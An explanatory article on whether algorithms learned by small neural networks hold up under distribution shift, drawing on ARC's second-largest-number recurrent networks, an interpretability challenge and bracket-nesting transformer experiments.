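# Whether algorithms learned by neural networks hold outside their training data

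## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm, and how shifted data tests it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, engineers usually collect inputs with the right answers and run a training procedure that changes the weights little by little until the network's answers match. They then test the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training. A high score shows only that the network does well on inputs of the kind, and in the proportions, that the source supplies. The network may still give wrong answers on longer inputs or larger numbers, even when one exact rule covers every input to the task.

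Researchers study this gap on tasks such as sorting, addition or matching brackets, where they know the right answer to every possible input. In these studies, the training distribution is the process that generates the training examples, including how often each kind of input appears. An out-of-distribution input is one that this process never produces, or produces far more rarely than the test does. A distribution shift is a difference in how training and test inputs are sampled, with the right answer to each input unchanged.

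### Functions and algorithms

Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until none is out of order. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list for any given input, so they compute the same function, which is the full set of pairs of input and output, but they use different algorithms, the steps that lead from input to output. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the two to illustrate how several algorithms can reach one goal. The neuroscientist David Marr built the distinction between function and algorithm into an account of information processing in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Training produces the algorithm in such a model, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

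A network's learned algorithm is the step-by-step computation that its weights carry out. It is general if it is correct on every valid input of the task. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on most training inputs but wrong ones on many others. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make the same distinction for addition. They count any general method as competence, however different from the human one, but not a giant table of memorised sums. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* reports that small networks trained on clock arithmetic have arrived at two odd-looking methods that are equally accurate in theory.

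A network's answers alone are not always enough to identify its algorithm. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks with identical input-output behaviour, one with feedback loops and one without. Recordings from a single internal unit distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The algorithm matters even to someone who only wants correct answers, because nobody can test every input and the algorithm determines the answers on the untested ones.

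### Two rules, one training set

Suppose a string of 0s and 1s is valid if it consists of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, so 01 and 0011 are valid and 0101 is not. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string, and only 01 and 0011 are valid. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this case to compare two rules. The intended rule checks whether the two blocks are equally long, while the other accepts 01 and 0011 and rejects everything else. Both rules are right on every training string. They also agree on every string of five symbols, since none of those is valid. Among the 64 strings of six symbols, they disagree only on 000111.

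Both rules fit the data equally well. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data may pick the list, because listing two strings can take less space than spelling out the comparison. Which rule a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Every learner needs such a bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which (loosely) states that no learning method beats another on average if any function could have produced the data.

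The test result also depends on how the tester samples strings. The list is right on 254 of the 255 strings of up to seven symbols, or 99.6%, and its only error is 000111.

### Why training error puts no limit on test error

Write p(x) for the probability that the training distribution P produces input x, and q(x) for the same probability under the test distribution Q. Let L(x) be the network's loss on x: 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error under Q is then

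error under Q = Σ q(x) · L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. The last expression is an average over the training distribution, with the loss on each input multiplied by the ratio q(x)/p(x). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the identity to work that Shimodaira published in 2000. Statisticians call the setting covariate shift.

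Suppose a network fails on only one kind of input, which makes up a millionth of the training distribution P and half of the test distribution Q. Its error under P is 0.000001. Such inputs are 500,000 times as common under Q, so its error under Q is 0.5. Ninety-nine times out of 100, a held-out set of 10,000 examples from P would contain no such input, and the network would get a perfect score.

Dividing by p(x) makes sense only where p(x) is above zero. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) therefore requires that any input that can occur in the test can also occur in training. Inputs where q is positive and p is zero add their own term to the error under Q, and nothing measured on training data bounds that term. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof. Two tasks can have the same answers on every input that training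 can produce and opposite answers elsewhere. They generate the same training data, no matter how much is drawn from P, so the learner ends up with the same network for both, and that network must be wrong about the remaining inputs in at least one of the tasks.

An input can be possible under the training distribution but too rare to be likely to appear in the training set. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, trained networks on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, which are n a's followed by n b's. At each step, their sampling process added another a and b with probability 0.7 and otherwise stopped, so any n was possible, but an n of 73 or more would turn up only about once in 200 billion draws. The largest n in their training set of 1,000 strings was 21.

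### Overfitting to examples, overfitting to a distribution

In ordinary overfitting, a network memorises individual examples. Zhao illustrates this with addition on a five-hour clock. A network is trained on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. If it has stored only these three answers, it has no basis for answering 2 + 4. Testing it on held-out pairs from the same table of 25 reveals this without any distribution shift.

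A network that has overfit to the distribution is accurate on new inputs from the training distribution but wrong once the sampling changes. More examples from the same source usually reduce memorisation, but they don't correct a faulty rule that happens to be right on everything the source produces. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that score about equally on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, and concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose among them.

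### The networks and their parts

Most of the experiments use one of two designs. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state. In the simplest version each step computes

new state = ReLU(A · old state + B · input)

where A and B are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks that find the second-largest number in Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, are of this type. The same step repeats, so the network can run on a sequence of any length, but whatever it needs from earlier items has to fit into the state.

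A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all positions of the input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Its central operation is attention, carried out by units called attention heads. At each position, a head scores every position it may draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Because an average does not depend on order, designers usually supply the order separately through position encodings, which are either numbers that mark each item's place or adjustments to the scores based on the distance between two items. Both attention and position encodings can cause trouble on long inputs. The attention weights spread over more positions, and if the network has learned a separate encoding for each place, training never adjusted the encodings for places beyond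 the training length.

Training depends partly on chance, because a run's initial weights and the order of its data are random. A number called the random seed fixes both, and researchers often train many copies with different seeds to see whether a result is luck. They also often use weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. One common form adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. This penalty can keep changing a network after it fits its examples. Zhao describes how it may favour a shared rule over a memorised table, provided that the rule incurs a smaller penalty and training can reach it.

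### Ways of shifting the inputs

A distributional test compares a network's behaviour on inputs sampled in different ways, to find out which rule it follows. The simplest version uses inputs longer than any in training, and staying correct on them is called length generalisation. A network that handles 40 symbols and fails on 50 does not carry out a general algorithm, though the failure does not show why. Success at 50 eliminates only the rules that fail by that length. In the example above, a list that also contained 000111 and 00001111 would pass every test up to nine symbols and fail at ten.

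Experimenters can also keep the list length fixed and shift or rescale the values. Adding 100 to every number in a list, or doubling them all, does not change which one is second largest, so a correct algorithm must return the same position. A different answer shows that the network depends on the size of the numbers and not just on their order. An unchanged answer is evidence of a correct algorithm only if the network could have changed its answer. A ReLU network with no bias terms and an initial state of zero gives the same answer when its inputs are doubled, whatever its weights are, because all its output scores double and the highest one stays highest.

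A test can shift the data by making some inputs more common while keeping every input possible. If accuracy then drops, the network was already getting some of the rare inputs wrong. Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A network may pass such a test only because the shift was mild. In a toy model by Zhao, one feature of the input determines the right answer, and a second feature, a shortcut, agrees with that answer in a share of cases that varies between data sources. The accuracy of a network that follows only the shortcut equals that share, which might be 95% in training, 90% on a slightly different source, and 10% on a source where the agreement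 has reversed. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically, for a trained solution that is harmless on one shifted source and fails on another.

When researchers can name the rival rules in advance, they can build a disambiguating test set, made up of inputs on which two rules that agree on all the training data give different answers. The string 000111 is a one-input example. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of bracket strings in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* to separate networks that count brackets from networks that check their nesting. The result is more specific than an accuracy figure because a wrong answer points to a particular rival. But the test can miss rules that researchers didn't list. For example, a rule that accepts 01, 0011 and anything longer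 than four symbols also gets 000111 right. The test set therefore needs both strings that should be accepted and strings that should be rejected, with enough variety to catch rules nobody thought of.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on new examples, can test the network on a new question while the rules behind the inputs stay the same. For example, a network might predict moves in a board game where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues invent new tasks whose answers depend only on such an underlying state, fine-tune the network on a few examples and check its answers to other inputs. If the network has organised its inputs by position, it should give the same new answer for two sequences that reach the same position, and often different answers for sequences that reach different positions. A network that fails does not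 use the position when it generalises from little data, even if its original predictions are excellent. It might still hold the position in some form that the short extra training did not pick up. Passing is good evidence that the network can use the position for new tasks, but weaker evidence that it used the position to make its original predictions.

### Failures without a wrong rule, passes without a general one

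Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how closely behaviour meets a standard on a given test, from competence, which is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A network can fail a test because of a limit that has little to do with the rule.

Limited precision is the clearest case. The networks of Lan and colleagues were LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory follows the update

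new memory = f · old memory + i · g

where f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1. The authors built one such network by hand. With both gates at 1, and g equal to +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the network is right for every n. Now let f be 0.99 instead. For n = 3 the final count is off by less than a tenth. For n = 73 the memory reaches only 52 after the last a, and it is back at zero after about 42 of the 73 b's. The idea is still counting, but the counter leaks.

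The best network that Lan and colleagues trained, out of 3,360 configurations, behaved similarly. It was correct up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. (They had selected it by its loss on strings with n from 22 to 71, so its success there is not very surprising.) The error does not seem to be bad luck. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from perfect weights, and standard training moved the networks away from them, with or without a penalty on large weights. Yet exact weights can exist for very long computations. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) had the language model GPT-6-Astra construct, modify and analyse small networks by working on their weights, without any training. It passed all 448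 test cases in which the weights it received determined the right answer, including some with computations of a million steps.

A network can also run out of memory. *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths* (2020) points out that a number of finite precision can take only finitely many values. A network that uses those values to store its input, rather than to track a fixed set of states, will fail once the input is long enough, though that length may be well beyond anything in training.

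When language models fail on larger puzzles, the length of the answer may be the cause. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models' accuracy collapses on larger puzzles of this sort. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed this to the answer format and reported that models did very well, though in few trials, when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The reply was that models also fail at a river-crossing puzzle of 11 moves, where length is very unlikely to be the cause.

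Such disputes call for an experiment that changes only the suspected limit, for instance by giving the same network more numerical precision or the same model a more compact way to answer. The pattern of errors is also a clue, because a leaking counter becomes less accurate as strings get longer, while a wrong rule can fail on any string where it differs from the right rule, even a very short one. Neither is a general algorithm by the strict definition, and either one gives a user the wrong answer for n = 73, but they need different repairs.

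A pass on shifted data should be treated as cautiously as a failure, because the network may be using a heuristic that works on the test inputs but fails further out. Researchers therefore also examine the network's internals. One method is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see whether its behaviour depends on that part. If a network seems to count, but removing the supposed counter leaves its answers intact, then either the explanation is wrong or another part does the same job. Li and colleagues found that an ablation's effect on familiar inputs was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore have to repeat an ablation on the shifted inputs, unless the network is small enough for someone to write out its whole computation.

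## Finding the second-largest number with a very small network

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC had spent most of its time on one family, recurrent networks that take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. An ordinary program can do this in a few lines by storing the two largest numbers so far, with their positions, and updating them as each new number arrives. ARC's networks learned the task from lists of random numbers drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so almost all the training numbers lay between −3 and 3.

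For a list of n numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, each network computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A · hₜ + B · xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

scores = C · hₙ

The hidden state h has one number per neuron, and A, B and C are tables of weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The network has no bias terms, which are constants that many networks add at each step regardless of the input. ARC describes three networks of this type in detail and built better ones by hand.

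| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

The table C has one row per position, so a network trained on ten numbers has no score for an eleventh. These networks therefore cannot show length generalisation, unlike networks that sort by repeating a learned step, and a tester has to shift the values of the numbers instead.

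### Two numbers, ten weights

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it exactly. Its first step turns x₀ into the state (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives back x₀, whatever its sign, and the next step uses this to produce

h₂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The scores are then x₁ − x₀ for position 0 and x₀ − x₁ for position 1. For the list 3, 5 the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 0.

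The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off. ARC worked out the difference between its two scores, position 1 minus position 0, which always has the form

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of the wedges the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee a right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, one on the side where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. There the network gets every close pair right only if a₀ equals a₁. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, which leaves a thin sliver beside the line where D has the wrong sign. From this ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured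 rate.

Nothing in the design makes a₀ and a₁ equal, so training had to tune the weights to bring them close. ARC measured, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that its explanation relied on. Of about 40 bits, 22 came from the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges. Training stopped slightly short of exact equality, probably because pairs in the sliver are rare and nearly tied, so getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

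### Scaling the list and shifting it

Multiplying every number in a list by a positive constant c cannot change the answer of any of the three networks. They have no bias terms and start from a state of zero, and ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so every state and score is also multiplied by c. Testing the largest network on numbers drawn with a standard deviation of 50 would therefore give 95.3% again and reveal nothing about its algorithm.

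Adding c to every number is a more informative test. The right answer stays the same, but in the ten-weight network the difference between the scores becomes

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ + (a₀ − a₁)c

The last term pushes every answer towards the same position, and it grows with c. In the hand-built network, a₀ equals a₁, so the term is zero.

ARC's published figures are enough to put a limit on the damage when c is 100. What follows is a calculation from those figures and not a reported experiment. Plot each pair of numbers as a point. Under the training distribution all directions from the origin are equally likely, so an error rate of 1 in 13,000 means that the slivers on the two sides of the origin have a combined angle of 2π/13,000, or about 2⁻¹¹ radians. Adding 100 to both numbers moves the cloud of points to around (100, 100), which is 100√2 from the origin. Let θ be the angle of the sliver on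 that side. At that distance the sliver is about 100√2 · θ wide. A point's distance from the line x₀ = x₁, counted as negative on one side, still follows a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density near zero is 1/√(2π). The error rate is roughly the width times the density:

100√2 · θ / √(2π) = 100θ / √π

If the entire 2⁻¹¹ radians lies on the positive side, adding 100 raises the error rate to about 2.8%, some 350 times the original rate. If the two slivers are equally wide, adding 100 raises it to 1.4%. If the positive side has no sliver, adding 100 causes almost no errors, but subtracting 100 raises the rate to 2.8%. At least one of the two shifts must therefore raise the error rate to about 1.4% or more.

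The network has difficulty with pairs that are very close together relative to their size, not with large numbers themselves. Such pairs are rare in training, but adding 100 makes nearly every pair like that. Because scaling has no effect, the shift is equivalent to drawing numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The error rate of 2.8% is still low, and a tester with a small sample might conclude that the network had passed. By the same reasoning, adding 1,000 gives an error rate of up to about a quarter.

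If a large enough number c is added to every number in the list, nearly any network of this design does no better than chance, which is 50% for two numbers and 10% for ten. Dividing the shifted list by c does not affect the answer and gives 1 + x₀/c, 1 + x₁/c and so on, which approaches a list of ones as c grows. The network therefore ends up giving the position that it would give for a list of ones, whatever the original numbers were, unless its top scores for that list are exactly tied. How large c has to be depends on the weights, and ARC's figures are not enough to determine this for the two larger networks.

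By the strict definition, the ten-weight network has not learned a general algorithm. It compares the two numbers, but imprecisely, much as the recurrent networks of Lan and colleagues counted with a leaky counter. The same design can solve the task exactly with other weights, but training did not find them.

### Inside the 432-weight network

With sixteen neurons and ten steps, there are far too many combinations of active neurons to check one by one. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and found five. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, together keep the running maximum, the largest number so far. Writing n₂ and n₄ for their values and x for the incoming number, each step is approximately

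new n₂ = n₂ + n₄

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum n₂ + n₄ is the maximum before x arrives. ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄) is the amount by which x exceeds it, or zero if x is smaller. So n₂ becomes the old maximum and n₄ becomes the increase, if any. On the list 3, 1, 5, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes through (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the final sum is 5.

Three more neurons build on these. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the maximum of everything except the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 holds the maximum of everything except the third-to-last, both also minus the latest number. ARC calls such a quantity a leave-one-out maximum. It is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out 4 or 7 gives a maximum of 9, while leaving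 out 9 gives 7.

ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99%. It needs 22 neurons, which in this design means 726 weights instead of 432. This network shows that weights of this kind can express a much better solution, but not that sixteen neurons are enough for it. Other designs can do a similar task perfectly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) constructs a small transformer that marks the largest number in a list of any length. An attention head copies the largest number to every position, and a small network then checks whether the number already there equals it.

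The network may also have trouble with lists of negative numbers. Because its state starts at zero, the five neurons compute max(0, x₀, x₁, …) instead of the plain maximum. At the end of a training list, the zero affects these maxima only if fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens in 11 lists out of 1,024. But if 100 were subtracted from every number, then by the approximate weights that ARC gives, n₂ and n₄ would stay at zero throughout, and neurons 1, 6 and 7 would each hold only the latest number with its sign reversed. None of the five would then compare the numbers in the list. This result is also derived from the weights, not measured, and the other eleven neurons might make up for some of the loss.

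Most of those eleven are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not say what they do. It also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, or keep track of the errors that its approximations introduce. By ARC's standard, an explanation should let someone deduce the network's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running the network on random lists. ARC would consider meeting that standard for the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough. It studied only one copy of the network in this way, and the public copies trained with other random seeds may divide up the work differently.

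In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, one reader found that the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely fit a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest so far (or zero, if the second-largest is negative). The weights change with the number of steps since the largest number appeared. The fit accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets. These neurons therefore seem to carry the value of the second-largest number, but the reader could not explain how the network tracks that number's position.

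Another reader, Martin Keane, offered an answer to that. After a large number arrives, the state moves along a spiral over the later steps, and the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, separates lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after. Keane also found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the network relies on more than the five neurons that ARC could interpret. Someone replied asking for these patterns to be derived from the weights instead of observed in the network's behaviour. Keane did this in part by showing that, once the order and positions of the two largest numbers are fixed, much of the computation reduces to multiplication by a single table of numbers.

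To see the patterns more clearly, Keane had set every number except the two largest to zero. Accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100%, even though these inputs are out of distribution, since Gaussian sampling essentially never produces a list with eight exact zeros. The change preserves the right answer only when the second-largest number is positive, as it is in about 99% of lists. The result suggests that the network can locate two large numbers wherever they appear, and that its usual errors come from traces that the other eight leave in the state. But zeroing also removes every near-tie between the second- and third-largest numbers, and those lists are presumably among the hardest. Setting only the third-largest number to zero would help to tell the two explanations apart.

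Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on numbers with a different mean or a differently shaped distribution. ARC's later posts are mostly about estimating the behaviour of networks with random weights, but ARC also aims to predict the effects of changes in the input distribution. In *Returning to ARC*, written later in 2026, ARC's executive director argues that someone who understood why a model is accurate on its training data could predict when a distribution shift will make it less accurate. The calculation for the ten-weight network makes this kind of prediction on a tiny scale. The director gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for large models will be practical.

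### A network without its labelling rule

ARC knew what a correct solution to its task looks like, and could search the weights for parts of one. Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* discusses a contest whose participants lacked this knowledge. In February 2023, Casper wrote a secret function that gives each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 one of two labels. Casper then trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs and challenged others to recover the function from the trained network.

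The network labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. On a square grid, with one number along each side, the true labels form regions with sharp boundaries, some of them curved and one the straight line x + y = 133. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), StefanHex and a colleague concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes of these regions, in compressed form, and had learned no equations for them. Attention mattered little. With every head's attention weights frozen at their averages, the network still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly. The rest of the computation was close to laying two learned masks over the grid, then giving one label where both masks were above a threshold and the other label everywhere else. They thought it infeasible to recover the secret function from the weights, because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted their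 solution, with some reservations, as an explanation of how the network works in place of the function that the contest had asked for.

Another researcher later studied the same network and argued that it does have a coherent algorithm. In this account, the network assigns each row of the grid to one of a few patterns, such as a single label throughout or one switch partway along, and then estimates where any switch occurs. With all but four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer switched off, the network still gave the same label for 98.7% of the pairs. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single label, and tended to make the most in rows with two switches. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. In both accounts, the network learns approximate boundaries by fitting examples, and neither analysis found a formula for them in the weights.

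A high score on held-out pairs fits either account. They lay on the same grid as the training pairs, so a network that fills in labels from nearby examples does well on them. Its errors gather near the curved boundaries, and a test with more pairs from there would give a lower score without using any new kind of input. The network can't be tested on numbers above 112, where a formula would still apply and a memorised shape would not, because it represents each number by its own learned list of values and has none for larger numbers.

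## Bracket strings: counting or nesting

In a properly nested string of brackets, such as `(())()`, every closing bracket pairs with an opening bracket before it. Such a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but so do some strings that are not nested, such as `)(`. Li and colleagues built a training set on which counting brackets and checking nesting always give the same answer, and trained 270 small transformers on it. They then tested which check each network applied to strings where the two disagree.

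Let the depth d(j) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first j symbols. For a string of n symbols, the rules are

counting rule: accept if d(n) = 0

nesting rule: accept if d(n) = 0 and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n

In `())(()` the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The last depth is zero, so the counting rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the third depth is negative, which means the closing bracket there has no partner.

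The strings had even lengths from 2 to 40. Half of the training strings were nested and therefore satisfied both rules. The other half were random strings that satisfied neither rule, because the authors had removed every one with equal counts. That removal created the ambiguity. About 16% of all possible strings of 20 brackets have equal counts in a wrong order, so unfiltered random sampling would have supplied many of them. The test set consisted of 1,000 strings with equal counts in a wrong order.

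The training data does not establish nesting as the correct rule. Li and colleagues score by the nesting rule as a convention, so a network that rejects all 1,000 test strings scores 100% and one that accepts them all scores 0%. A network that scores 0% may still implement a fully general counting algorithm. The score therefore measures inductive bias, though that network would still give wrong answers to someone who wanted to check nesting.

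### Three kinds of behaviour

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The authors trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, with five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution.

The networks scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on the test strings. They formed three clusters when plotted by how similar their answers were. Networks in one cluster accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule does, and those in another rejected most strings, as the nesting rule does. Networks in the third scored about 55% and agreed with one another on almost every string.

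| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0% (pure counting) | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) | Rule that weight decay favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | counting |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | nesting |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | counting |

Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between, but their counts are less clear-cut. Counting was often exact, but only three networks rejected every test string, and the three-layer networks varied greatly. By their criterion, only 53% of the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended. Networks that came to favour nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training strings, so longer training might have changed the proportions.

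The third cluster contains 18 networks that accept a test string if it begins with an opening bracket and reject it otherwise. Their score of 55% follows from the make-up of the test set. Among strings of 2m symbols with equal counts, half begin with a closing bracket, and a share m/(m + 1) are not nested. Every string that begins with a closing bracket is among those that are not nested, so

share of test strings that begin with `)` = (1/2) ÷ (m/(m + 1)) = (m + 1)/(2m)

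which is 55% for strings of 20 symbols. On the training distribution, the same first-symbol heuristic would be right only 75% of the time, because it accepts half of the strings that it should reject. These networks scored above 99% there, so they cannot have been using it alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns the heuristic early in training and later suppresses it on familiar strings but not on others. Many one-layer networks did go through a phase of scoring about 55% on the test strings. All 18 networks in the cluster also had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which would tend to shrink weights that no longer help. The other 12 networks with that combination counted.

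However, a single rule would produce the same behaviour, one that accepts a string if its counts are equal and its first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule is right on every training string. On the test strings the counts are always equal, so only the first symbol makes a difference. The two accounts predict the same answer for every string of even length up to 40, whether it is nested, has unequal counts, or has equal counts but is badly ordered. Distinguishing them would require examining the network's internals or testing strings of other lengths. If the single rule is the better description, these networks went slightly beyond counting, since they check that d(j) ≥ 0 only at the first position.

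### Depth, weight decay and chance

No one-layer network learned to check nesting, probably because the check takes two stages. An attention head can compute the depth at each position by averaging over the brackets so far, but a later layer then has to check whether any depth is negative. Counting needs only the final depth. However, two-layer networks tended towards nesting more than three-layer ones did. The number of heads made no significant difference. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which all scored above 60%, closer to nesting than to counting. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights, against 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

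Weight decay, a regularisation penalty on large weights, pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. At the strongest setting, all 30 two-layer networks favoured nesting. Weight decay also made networks of the same design behave more alike. People often say that regularisation favours the simpler rule, which here seems to be counting, since it has the shorter definition and networks usually settle on it sooner. But the same rule can require larger weights in one design than in another, and so incur a larger penalty. It remains unclear why the preference reverses between two layers and three.

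Test scores also depended on chance. With every other setting fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often moved the score by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. One trained network is therefore poor evidence of what its design tends to learn.

An earlier study had found the same thing with ordinary language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using a large set of sentence pairs called MNLI. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

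McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to show whether a network attends to grammar or relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best run was far from reliable, so the runs did not divide into networks that had the right rule and networks that lacked it. Li and colleagues had filtered their bracket strings to make them ambiguous, but nobody had done this to MNLI. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many stopping points that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the runs that did better on word-overlap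 examples and the runs that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

### What attention patterns predict

Li and colleagues also tested whether a network's internals, recorded only on familiar strings, could predict which rule it would follow on the test strings.

They examined attention at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. Some heads gave every position of negative depth more attention than every other position, or did the reverse. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Of the two-layer and three-layer networks with at least one such head on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Li and colleagues point to earlier work in which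 transformers checked nesting with nearly uniform attention, which this method would not detect.

A predictor like this is useful only if it adds to what can be predicted from the training settings alone. The authors compared predictors by the probability that each ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Predictor | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
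|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For someone who has already trained many networks with the same settings, the settings are more informative than the attention patterns. The attention patterns help without such a record, although a score of 0.73 still leaves many mistakes.

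The patterns can predict a mechanism without being part of it. In an ablation, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the symbols so far. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only half a percentage point on average. Scores on the test strings changed a great deal, in both directions, and the changes on the two sets had a correlation of just 0.24. A network may have several ways of getting familiar strings right, but fewer for the unusual test strings.

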